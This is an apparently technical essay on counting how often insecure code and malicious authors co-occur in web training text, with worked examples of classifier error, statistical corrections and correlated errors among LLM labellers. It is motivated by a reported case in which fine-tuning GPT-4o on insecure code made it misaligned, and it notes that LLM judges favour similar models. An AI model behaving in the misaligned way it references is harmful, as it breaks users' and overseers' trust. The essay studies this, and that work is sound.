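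Hojel and colleagues take this as a reason to use models as the reference, which may well be sound for subject and document type. But two models can also agree because they share a bias. If both label unclear motives as good faith, they will give most hidden attackers the same wrong label. Idahl and colleagues tested their labels against Gemini-3-Pro and acknowledge that high agreement could hide shared errors.

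A better test of intent would use documents whose authors' motives are known from outside the text, so that the labels could be checked against right answers. It could draw some malicious authors from court records and careless ones from developers who reported their own mistakes. Neither group would be typical; the malicious authors, for example, would all be people who got caught.

Rarity makes any such test harder. Two labellers who each flagged a random 0.1% of documents would agree on 99.8% of the corpus, but with a kappa of 0. A random set of 2,017 documents from the invented corpus would contain about two with insecure code and almost certainly none with both concepts, so the test set needs extra examples of each concept. The training set does too, because a random sample the size of FineWeb-Edu's, 460,000 pages, would contain about 460 examples of insecure code and nine of insecure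 code by a malicious author.

Some of the documents that matter most may also get no label. When Idahl and colleagues created their training data, the content filters of commercial models sometimes blocked the annotation of problematic documents, and the researchers had to label a small subset by hand. Malicious pages are more likely than recipes to trigger such a filter, so they would be overrepresented among the unlabeled documents.

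### The price of reading everything

Hojel and colleagues needed about 90,000 GPU-hours to label their 23.6 billion documents:

90,000 × 3,600 seconds / 23.6 billion ≈ 0.014 GPU-seconds per document

At that rate, the invented corpus of 1 billion documents would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. With the 512 GPUs that Essential-Web used, the job would finish in less than eight hours. Larger models take longer:

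| Labelling 1 billion documents | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Essential-Web's small model (0.5 billion parameters) | 3,800 |
| propella-1, largest model (4 billion parameters) | 10,300 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with full instructions | 198,000 |

The comparison is rough because the teams used different GPUs and documents of different lengths. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the first row would cost about $7,600 and the last about $400,000.

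The small model also needs training labels. Essential-Web trained on 82 billion tokens, but training on 12 billion gave about the same agreement. Those 12 billion tokens are roughly 12 million documents, which the large model could label in about 2,400 GPU-hours. Rare labels might need more documents, or a sample chosen to contain them.

Providers of commercial models charge by the token. At 1,000 tokens per document, a billion documents would contain 1 trillion tokens. If we also assume a price of $2 per million input tokens, the documents alone would cost $2 million to process. Instructions as long as Essential-Web's would raise the bill to about $6 million, unless the provider charged less for text repeated in every request. Using a separate prompt for each of the two labels would double the input. The model's answers would cost extra, and answers as long as Qwen2.5-32B's, at 791 tokens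 per document, would be expensive because they would total 791 billion tokens.

These sums are small next to the cost of training a leading model, but large for an academic group studying one question. Each new definition also requires the model to read the corpus again. Hojel and colleagues suggest that a future version could save an embedding of each document. A new label would then take little computation, if the embedding had kept the relevant detail.

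### Labelling a random sample

A count can be estimated from a random sample, without labeling every document. As calculated earlier, a sample of 1 million documents from the invented corpus would contain about 20 with both concepts. At the assumed price, labeling the sample with a commercial model would cost $2,000, or about $6,000 with long instructions. This would also avoid the errors that distillation adds, because the project wouldn't need a small model.

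The 20 documents with both concepts limit the precision. When events are rare, the standard error of a count is about its square root:

relative standard error = √20 / 20 ≈ 22%

The 95% confidence interval for the lift would run from about 6 to 14. That is too wide to compare two corpora, but it is enough to show that an association exists, since without one the sample would contain only about two documents with both concepts. This assumes that the labels are right. With concepts this rare, even a low rate of false positives could outnumber the 20 real cases.

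Halving the error requires four times as many documents. A relative error of 10% requires a sample with about 100 documents that contain both concepts, which means labelling 5 million documents for about $10,000. The size of the corpus hardly affects the error. If the same share of documents had both concepts, a sample of a million documents from a corpus of 23.6 billion would give the same relative error.

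### Sampling the likely documents more heavily

Stratified sampling can reduce the error without more reading. The researcher divides the corpus into groups, called strata, reads a larger share of the documents in groups likely to contain the concepts, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Sampling from bands of an embedding ranking, described earlier, is one version. Existing labels can also define the groups. In Essential-Web, selecting documents by the subject codes for computer science and software keeps 7.6% of the corpus and 97% of the pages from 30 websites chosen for their programming content. Restricting the selection further by document type keeps 4.9% of the corpus and 96% of those pages.

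Suppose a similar filter marks 50 million documents in the invented corpus as likely. The team labels 500,000 of these and 500,000 of the other 950 million. Each document with both concepts then counts as 100 if it comes from the marked group and as 1,900 if it comes from the rest. The result depends on how many of the 20,000 documents with both concepts the filter has marked:

| Invented corpus: share marked by the filter | Expected finds, marked group | Expected finds, rest | Relative standard error |
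|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 5.3 | 22% |
| 20% | 40 | 8.4 | 28% |

If the filter marks 95%, the error is less than half that of a random sample of the same size. If it marks half, the error is no lower than a random sample's, and if it marks 20%, it is higher. The estimate is right on average in every row only because the team also labels documents outside the marked group.

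The team can't easily tell which row of the table applies. Even if it finds no document with both concepts among the half million it checks from outside the marked group, the filter could still have missed up to about 5,700 such documents, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The 97% figure for Essential-Web's subject codes doesn't settle the question either, because it comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where almost every page is about programming. Malicious authors may post code in less obvious places, as in the example of the macro for the old boss.

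The filter should therefore mark too many documents as likely rather than too few, because missing a relevant document can add 1,900 to the error, while marking a harmless one adds only a little reading. A team could mark every document that matches a long list of search terms, ranks high in an embedding search, or has a subject code for software. Each method misses different documents, so using all three should miss fewer than using any one, though they will probably still miss code that was deliberately written to look ordinary.

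## How far do labelling errors distort the count?

A classifier that makes few mistakes can still give a badly wrong count when the concept is rare. The main danger is low specificity. Specificity is the share of documents without the concept that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Nearly every document in a web corpus lacks a rare concept, so even a small rate of false flags can produce more false cases than real ones.

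### Two good classifiers and a measured lift of 1.11

Suppose a team runs two classifiers over the invented corpus, one for insecure code and one for malicious authors. Each has 90% recall and 99% specificity, and their errors are independent.

The first classifier flags 900,000 of the 1,000,000 documents with insecure code. It also flags 1% of the other 999 million, which adds 9,990,000. The total is 10.89 million, almost eleven times the true number. The second classifier flags 1,800,000 documents by malicious authors and 9,980,000 others, or 11.78 million in all.

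The documents that both classifiers flag come from all four cells of the original table:

| Invented corpus: true content | Documents | Chance of both flags | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code and malicious author | 20,000 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 16,200 |
| Insecure code only | 980,000 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% | 8,820 |
| Malicious author only | 1,980,000 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% | 17,820 |
| Neither | 997,020,000 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% | 99,702 |
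| Total | 1,000,000,000 | | 142,542 |

If the flags were unrelated, about 128,284 documents would have both (10.89 million × 11.78 million / 1 billion). The number with both is 142,542, so the measured lift is 142,542 / 128,284, or 1.11, although the true lift is 10. About 70% of the documents with both flags have neither concept.

The association is still in the data. The overlap exceeds chance by about 14,300 documents, which is most of the true excess of 18,000. But the true excess stands out against 2,000 chance overlaps, and the measured one against 128,300. For rare concepts, the effect on the lift is roughly:

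measured lift − 1 ≈ (true lift − 1) × precision for A × precision for B

Here the precisions are 8.3% and 15.3%, so the lift's excess over 1 shrinks from 9 to about 0.11. With a billion documents, a lift of 1.11 is far too large to be sampling noise. But a slight tendency for both classifiers to make mistakes on the same pages could also produce a lift this small.

Better recall would hardly help. If both classifiers found every real case, the measured lift would rise only to 1.13. Better specificity makes a large difference:

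| Invented corpus: specificity of both classifiers, at 90% recall | Measured lift |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.11 |
| 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 99.99% | 8.7 |
| 100% | 10 |

For the count to be close to the truth, each classifier must wrongly flag no more than about one document in 10,000. An ordinary test set is too small to show whether a classifier meets that limit. Essential-Web used 2,017 random documents. On a sample of that size, a classifier with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about two documents, and one with 99.99% specificity would most likely wrongly flag none.

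### Working backwards from the flagged rate

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with screening tests for rare diseases. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and they gave a correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of positive results:

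flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For insecure code, the flagged rate is 1.089%. The formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is exactly 0.1%.

The trouble is that someone has to supply the specificity, and the answer depends heavily on it:

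| Invented corpus: assumed specificity | Corrected rate of insecure code | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.012% | −124,000 |
| 99.0% | 0.100% | 1,000,000 |
| 99.1% | 0.212% | 2,120,000 |

The formula subtracts a false-flag rate of about 1% from a flagged rate of 1.089%, so a small error in the false-flag rate causes a large relative error in the difference. An error of 0.1 percentage points either roughly doubles the count or makes it negative, depending on its direction. Errors in recall matter much less; assuming 80% recall when it was 90% would give 0.113% instead of 0.1%.

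The error also affects the lift. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the measured excess of double flags over chance is the true excess multiplied by 0.89 twice, once for each classifier. Dividing the measured excess of 14,258 by 0.89² recovers the true excess of 18,000, and with the right base rates the lift is 10. If the team assumed a specificity of 99.1% for insecure code, it would calculate a lift of 5.2.

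Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, complain that the estimator often gives negative answers and treats the accuracy of the test as known. Rogan and Gladen did publish a variance formula that allows for uncertain accuracy, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the resulting confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

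Edwards and colleagues use data from an East African health study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The estimate of the test's specificity, 96.9%, came from a separate study of only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the specificity.

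A team with the invented corpus would need a far larger validation set. The standard error of a specificity estimated from r documents without the concept is:

standard error = √(specificity × (1 − specificity) / r)

To bring it down to 0.01 percentage points, r has to be 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001², or 990,000. Even then, this source alone would leave an error of about 11% in the count of insecure code. A random sample of a million documents would contain about 1,000 with insecure code, so people who labelled the whole sample by hand could estimate the count to about 3% without a classifier.

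The correction works much better for common concepts. If a fifth of all documents had the concept, the same mistake about specificity would change the answer from 20% to 20.1%.

### Reading a sample of the flagged documents

Precision takes much less work to measure. The team draws 10,000 documents at random from the 10.89 million flagged for insecure code and reads them. About 826 contain insecure code, which gives a precision of 8.3% with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, or about 3% of the estimate. Multiplying the precision by 10.89 million gives 900,000 correctly flagged documents, give or take 30,000.

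The team can do the same for malicious authors, where precision is 15.3%, and for the documents with both flags, where 11.4% really have both concepts. It then has 900,000, 1,800,000 and 16,200 confirmed cases:

lift = 16,200 × 1 billion / (900,000 × 1,800,000) = 10

This takes 30,000 readings, and sampling gives the lift a standard error of about 5%. Reading removes the false flags. As with word search, the missed cases cancel out of the lift if the two classifiers miss them independently.

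The readers must also be accurate, because more than nine tenths of the documents they check were wrongly flagged. If they accepted 1% of those, they would add about 92 documents to the 826, and the count would be 11% too high.

The number of real cases among the unflagged documents remains unknown. In this example, 100,000 of the 989 million unflagged documents contain insecure code, or about one in 9,900. A reader who went through 10,000 of them would expect to find one. Even if the reader found none, there could still be about 300,000 missed cases.

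This gap can change the lift a great deal. Suppose malicious authors disguise the flaws they write, so the classifier finds only 45% of those flaws but 90% of everyone else's. The three samples of flagged documents would then give a lift of about 5, and we couldn't detect the problem from those samples.

### Adding hand labels to a billion machine labels

To cover the missed cases as well, a team can hand-label a random sample from the whole corpus and use it to correct the machine labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way of doing this. For a rate, the simplest version is:

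estimate = average machine label, whole corpus + average of (hand label − machine label), hand-labelled sample

Labels are 1 for documents with the concept and 0 for the rest. For insecure code, the machine labels average 1.089%. In a random sample that is also labelled by hand, the machine labels average 0.989 percentage points higher than the hand labels. Subtracting this difference from the machine average gives an estimate of 0.1%. The estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are badly biased, and it doesn't require knowing the classifier's recall or specificity or assuming anything about how the classifier works.

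The estimate that combines machine labels with hand labels is right on average but imprecise. With a hand-labelled sample of 10,000, its standard error is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate being estimated. Counting the hand labels alone would give a standard error of 0.032 percentage points. The machine labels make the estimate less precise because the sample contains only about ten real cases and about 100 false flags, and the number of false flags varies by chance from sample to sample.

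A later form of the estimator multiplies every machine label by a tunable weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is guaranteed to be no higher than with hand labels alone. For insecure code, the best λ is about 0.08, and the standard error falls from 0.032 to 0.030 percentage points. A billion machine labels therefore reduce the error by about 4%. For a concept present in a fifth of documents, labels from the same classifier would reduce it by more than half.

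For documents with both concepts, the gain is similarly small, at about 5%. The larger obstacle is that 10,000 random documents contain 0.2 such documents on average, so four samples in five would contain none. Confidence intervals usually require a sample large enough for the errors to average out, and a sample with no real cases is too small for that.

Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, lets a team hand-label some documents with a higher probability than others. It replaces each machine label with a corrected one:

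corrected label = machine label + (hand label − machine label) / probability of being read

Documents that nobody reads keep their machine label. Suppose a flagged document had a one in 14 chance of being read, and the reader finds that the flag is false. Its corrected label is 1 − 14, or −13, which offsets the similar false flags that nobody checked. The team can then use the corrected labels in an average or a regression. The method requires every document to have a known chance of being read, above zero. On 18 social-science tasks, it had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right value about as often as they should.

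For rare pairs, the team can use this like the stratified sampling described earlier, with the two flags defining the groups. The next table shows what happens if it reads 10,000 documents from each group:

| Invented corpus: flags | Documents | Really have both concepts | Expected finds | Each find adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 142,542 | 16,200 | 1,136 | 14 |
| Insecure code only | 10.7 million | 1,800 | 1.7 | 1,075 |
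| Malicious author only | 11.6 million | 1,800 | 1.5 | 1,164 |
| Neither | 977 million | 200 | 0.002 | 97,700 |

The first group gives a precise answer. In the last group, about one team in 500 would find a document with both concepts, which would raise its estimate from about 20,000 to almost 118,000. The other 499 would find none and estimate 19,800 on average, which is nearly right. But they couldn't know this, because finding none in 10,000 documents is compatible with up to about 290,000 cases in that group.

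Any hand-labelled sample also contains its labellers' mistakes. A reader who wrongly saw insecure code in one ordinary document out of 1,000 would double the estimated count, and neither method would correct this, because both rely on the hand labels being correct.

### Do different models give different answers?

Each classifier in the invented corpus has fixed error rates. In practice, error rates depend on which language model a researcher picks and how they word the prompt, and several teams have measured how much this changes the conclusions of real studies.

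Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had trusted labels, mostly assigned by people. They formed 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for instance that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the trusted labels and again with labels from 18 language models, using five to seven prompts per task.

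With GPT-4o's labels, the test found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the trusted labels showed none. Where the trusted labels showed a difference, the test missed it 32% of the time and got its direction wrong 4% of the time. Weighting the two kinds of case equally, the researchers put the overall risk of a wrong conclusion with GPT-4o's labels at 31%. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels.

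These percentages depend partly on how the study defined a wrong conclusion. A few changed labels can move a result near the significance threshold across it, and the risk of a false finding approached 70% for such results. Errors in the size of a difference are more relevant to a lift. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, its size was off by about 40% on average.

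Baumann and colleagues also found that for 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher who wanted a high or low lift could probably get it the same way, by choosing a convenient model and prompt.

They also tested corrections. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced false findings, but they missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points, than simply mixing hand and machine labels did. On average, using 1,000 hand labels alone worked best, with a risk of about 20%. That approach is hard to apply to a concept that appears at most once in 1,000 random documents.

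High accuracy offers limited protection, because it matters which documents a model gets wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show this with a simulated drug trial in which an annotator reads patients' notes for a side effect. The true effect of the drug is 1.0 on their scale:

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
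| Misses more side effects among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In a sense, the least accurate annotator comes closest to the truth, with an error of 0.38, compared with 0.43 for the third annotator and 0.63 for the second.

Yang and Wang then re-ran two published studies with eight language models in place of the original annotators. In a trial of a reading programme for schoolchildren, human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44 on essay quality, while the eight models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. In the other study, the original labels had shown that Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. Deciding whom a news item credits or blames takes interpretation, as deciding an author's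 motive does, and pairs of annotators disagreed on 29% to 66% of the items.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured how often newer models mislabel human writing as AI-generated. They asked 20 models, with 11 combinations of prompts and settings, whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models, so people presumably wrote all of them.

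The share flagged as AI ranged from 0% to 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none of the reviews when it received them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it received ten at once. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the test, flagged none in ten of the eleven combinations and 2% in the other. But even zero false flags out of 100 is compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 3%, and counting insecure code requires knowing that rate to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

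To stop researchers from choosing a convenient prompt, Thomas and colleagues propose publishing the prompt and analysis in advance, then running them on the next suitable model to come out. Of 23 combinations that flagged at least 3% of the reviews with one model, 17 flagged less than 3% with the next. Publishing in advance would protect a count of associations against deliberate selection, but researchers would still have to measure the next model's errors.

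Labels for intent are probably among the less stable ones. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compared differently worded prompts for the same task and found that labels changed much more on tasks requiring interpretation than on tasks anchored in factual knowledge. Taking a majority vote over several prompts reduces the influence of any one wording, but it requires more computation and can't remove a mistake that the model makes with every prompt.

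### Where readers disagree about intent

These corrections all assume that each document has a correct label. That isn't always true for malice, because careful readers can disagree about cases like the forum answers described earlier, whose text is consistent with either sabotage or carelessness.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured how closely their own labels for political texts agreed. The three worked separately, following the same written instructions, and labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but can cover more than two annotators, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. They had no joint training, so an experienced team would probably have agreed more often.

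Thirteen language models labelled the same texts with the same instructions as the human labellers. All but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that divided the humans. On a scale from 0 for unanimous models to 0.5 for an even split, their disagreement averaged about 0.08 where the humans agreed and about 0.25 where they didn't. This suggests that many apparent labelling errors come from unclear texts or instructions.

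Baumann and colleagues found no significant relation between how much human annotators agreed on a task and the risk of drawing wrong conclusions from machine labels, but they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed before testing the models. Models can evidently fail even on texts that people find clear. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested models only on comments where the human annotators agreed, and the models still generally failed to match them. All the models did very poorly at recognising an unclear answer, which is worrying for a count that depends on an "intent cannot be told" label.

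Clearer instructions can help. After Nakamura and colleagues wrote more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases, their alpha on whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics rose from 0.27 to 0.64. For texts that remain ambiguous, they recommend reporting a range, like the one in the last section for authors whose intent is unclear.

This range can be very wide for a lift. Suppose readers of the invented corpus agree that 1,500,000 documents show a malicious author and disagree about another 5,000,000. Among the million documents with insecure code, they agree on 12,000 and disagree about another 100,000.

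| Invented corpus: disputed authors counted as malicious | P(B\|A) | P(B) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.15% | 8 |
| All | 11.2% | 0.65% | 17 |
| Only those with insecure code | 11.2% | 0.16% | 70 |
| Only those without insecure code | 1.2% | 0.64% | 1.9 |

The last two rows are extremes, but the readers' labels can't rule them out. More hand labels would reduce the sampling error in each figure but wouldn't show which one to use.

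A strict rule, such as counting authors as malicious only if they state a wish to do harm, could remove most of the disagreement among readers. But the count would then leave out people who hide a flaw and say nothing, who are the closest match to the assistant in the insecure-code experiment.

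## Is it circular to measure the association with a language model?

The calculations in the last section mostly assumed that a classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the association being measured. That may be false for a language model. If the model already associates insecure code with malice, its labels can reflect that association, and a researcher who counts them will find it whether or not it is in the documents.

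Four problems could make such a count circular. The labelling model may infer malice from the insecure code. It may get both labels wrong on the same documents. It learned from much the same web text as the model whose behaviour the count is meant to explain. The researcher may also have chosen the definitions after seeing the results of fine-tuning. Each problem can occur without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

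### Inferring malice from the code

Some code reveals a motive. A login function that admits anyone who types one secret name is hard to write by accident. But the unsafe database query from earlier doesn't show that its author was malicious, because careless programmers write such queries every day. If a model labels the author malicious because the query is unsafe, it is inferring malice from the insecure code, so it will find an association between the two in any corpus that contains such queries.

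It takes very little of this to ruin the count. Suppose the two concepts were unrelated in the invented corpus, so that only 2,000 documents had both. Suppose also that the classifier labels every author correctly, except that it calls 2% of the innocent authors of insecure code malicious. That adds 19,960 documents to the 2,000:

measured lift = 21,960 × 1 billion / (1,000,000 × 2,019,960) ≈ 10.9

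The classifier makes one mistake per 50,000 documents, well within the limit of one in 10,000 from the last section. It still produces a lift of about 11 where there is no real association, because all its mistakes fall on documents with insecure code.

Psychologists call this kind of spillover a halo effect, in which a general impression of something, or one of its traits, affects how people judge its other traits. Language models show it too. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that models used as judges tend to give similar scores on different criteria even when an answer is objectively weaker on some of them.

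Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in the scores that 12 models gave student essays on five skills. After using a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each rater's strictness, Sunkavalli counted any remaining correlation between a rater's five scores as halo. The median correlation was 0.31 when six of the cheaper models scored all five skills in one call, and 0.16 when they scored each skill in a separate call.

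Using separate calls to check for insecure code and malice would therefore probably help. But even if that cut the share of innocent authors wrongly labeled malicious from 2% to 1%, the measured lift would still be about 6.

### Getting both labels wrong on the same documents

A model can also make related mistakes without inferring one label from the other. For example, in a page from a crime novel, a hacker might type a few lines of invented code. The page contains no working code and its author means no harm, but a model could easily flag it for both concepts.

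The last section's two classifiers, with 90% recall and 99% specificity, gave a measured lift of 1.11. Their errors were independent, so only about 1% of one classifier's false flags fell on documents that the other had wrongly flagged too. Now suppose that a tenth of each classifier's false flags fall on the same documents. Among documents with neither concept, the chance of two false flags rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. The table compares the original corpus with one in which the concepts are unrelated:

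| Invented corpus: true content | Chance of both flags | Flagged by both if the true lift is 10 | Flagged by both if the true lift is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code and malicious author | 81% | 16,200 | 1,620 |
| Insecure code only | 0.9% | 8,820 | 8,982 |
| Malicious author only | 0.9% | 17,820 | 17,982 |
| Neither | 0.1% | 997,020 | 997,002 |
| Total | | 1,039,860 | 1,025,586 |

Each classifier flags as many documents as before, so chance alone would still give about 128,284 double flags:

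true lift of 10: 1,039,860 / 128,284 ≈ 8.1

true lift of 1: 1,025,586 / 128,284 ≈ 8.0

A researcher who measured 8.1 could not conclude from it that malice and insecure code are associated, because a corpus with no association would have given 8.0. The two totals differ by 14,274 documents, and the same difference would arise if the classifiers shared 10.14% of their false flags instead of 10%. Nobody could know that share precisely enough to rule out this explanation.

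A Rogan-Gladen-type correction makes things worse because it assumes independent errors. Applied to the first total, it gives about 1.15 million documents with both concepts, although only a million contain insecure code. The team would at least notice that this is impossible. But if the classifiers shared only 2% of their false flags, the corrected lifts would be 73 and 64, which are possible but badly wrong.

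### Do different models make different mistakes?

One response is to have one developer's model label the code and another's label the motives. This prevents the first answer from influencing the second, and it removes mistakes peculiar to one model. But models from different developers share many mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for a common developer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same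 answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For each text, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

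independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. By a rough estimate, ten human labels were equivalent to four to six independent votes.

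Other panels have had similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimated that 32 models were worth about two votes on the same kind of task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth about 3.5 votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper, faster kind of judge made many of the same mistakes as language models. *JABER* (2026) proposes a quality-control method that continues to consider both accuracy and shared bias as explanations for agreement as new labels come in.

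These studies compare models that answer the same question. None of them measured whether one model's mistakes about code fall on the same documents as another model's mistakes about motives, which we need to know for the lift. That correlation is probably lower than Kohli's 0.391, but the correlation in the invented example, where a tenth of the false flags are shared, is only about 0.09.

Some documents may also be hard for any model to label. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026), eight classifiers each answered 20 prompts 100 times. On any single prompt, their answers varied almost independently. Across prompts, the correlation between two classifiers reached 0.69, because the same prompts were difficult for both. Human disagreement doesn't fully explain which texts are difficult. In Kohli's main test, it explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent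 voters.

Choosing models that differ from one another could help somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how different two models are by compressing their answers together. If the combined file is much smaller than the two separate files, the answers share many patterns. They then scored how often 38 models made the same mistakes on other tests, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, where 0 is chance. Careful selection might halve the shared errors, but that would still leave enough to spoil the count of a rare pair of concepts.

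### Learning from the same web

When a page doesn't reveal a motive, a model that has to label the motive relies on what it learned in training. Its label for an unexplained flaw in a forum answer is then mostly a guess based on other pages. Adding up millions of such guesses measures the association the model already learned.

News reports can make this measurement misleading. Suppose the web has thousands of stories about attackers who exploit insecure code, but forum answers with insecure code almost never come from attackers. A model could learn the association from the stories and apply it to the forum answers. The count would then wrongly show an association among people who write insecure code. The researcher would be right that the training text links the two ideas, but wrong about which documents link them and how often.

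The model under study may have learned the same association from the same stories, or from later training that the corpus doesn't include. In either case, a classifier that shares the association will seem to explain the model's behaviour. Using another company's classifier does little to fix this if both companies trained on similar text.

The bias can affect both the association and the behaviour it should explain. In the insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o graded the answers of a fine-tuned GPT-4o. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. If one model labelled the corpus and also graded the fine-tuned model's answers, how it classifies malice would influence both measurements.

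A static analyser can detect insecure code without having learned anything from the web, but no comparable tool exists for intent. The analyser is a program that checks code against fixed rules, such as a rule against joining user input to a database command. It misses flaws that no rule covers, but its results don't depend on who wrote the code.

### Choosing the definitions after the result

Anyone who now counts how often insecure code and malice occur together already knows that training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. If "malicious author" gave a lift of 1, meaning no association, they could try "edgy author" or "sarcastic author" and cite earlier work to support either choice. They could also count only insecure code in forum answers, or only insecure code without a warning.

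Five definitions of one concept and four of the other make 20 pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of showing a spurious association, and the pairs were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Related definitions aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. Counting more documents wouldn't help, since at web scale a spurious association is more likely to come from labelling errors than from sampling noise.

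Writing down the definitions before the count limits this freedom, but some of it remains for insecure code because the result of that fine-tuning is public. A cleaner test would use a dataset that nobody has trained a model on yet. The team would define the concepts from the training examples, count them, publish a prediction, and only then run the fine-tuning.

Sunkavalli's study shows that such a plan is useful but can't foresee every bad comparison, so someone still has to decide which ones to recheck. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data and reported two predictions that failed. One comparison seemed to show more halo in models than in trained human raters, passing its threshold by only 0.016, but the models and the people had scored different essays. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone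 of the two human raters. Sunkavalli acknowledges that this extra check came after seeing the first result and that a clear failure might not have prompted it.

### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the code when judging intent, and the prose when judging security | Most inference from one label to the other | Clues in the visible half; hidden motives that no longer show |
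| Swap one element and see whether the other label moves | Nothing directly, but it measures the inference | Doubt about which changes are mistakes |
| Use separate models | The influence of one answer on the next; one model's quirks | Errors that many models share |
| Have people label blind | Errors of language models | People's own stereotypes; high cost |
| Fix the definitions in advance | The choice of a convenient definition | Definitions that turn out to be poor |
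| Use outside records of intent | Guesses about motives | A bias toward people who got caught |

Hiding half of each document takes little effort, but the other half often reveals what was hidden. A function called `steal_passwords` reveals the motive to the security labeller, and the sentence "just open all the permissions" reveals the flaw to the intent labeller. The team would also have to hide comments and rename functions.

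Masking the code also removes real evidence of malice. The macro for the old boss still looks malicious without its code, because the title suggests the motive. But without the code, an attacker who posts a flawed function under "Hope this helps!" looks like any other volunteer. The masked count would miss authors who conceal their intent, as a strict rule for malice would, so a low lift would be hard to interpret.

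Swapping keeps the whole document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested for the halo effect this way. A model judged one attribute of an item, then judged it again with a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute added. A shift in the same direction as the description counted as a halo effect.

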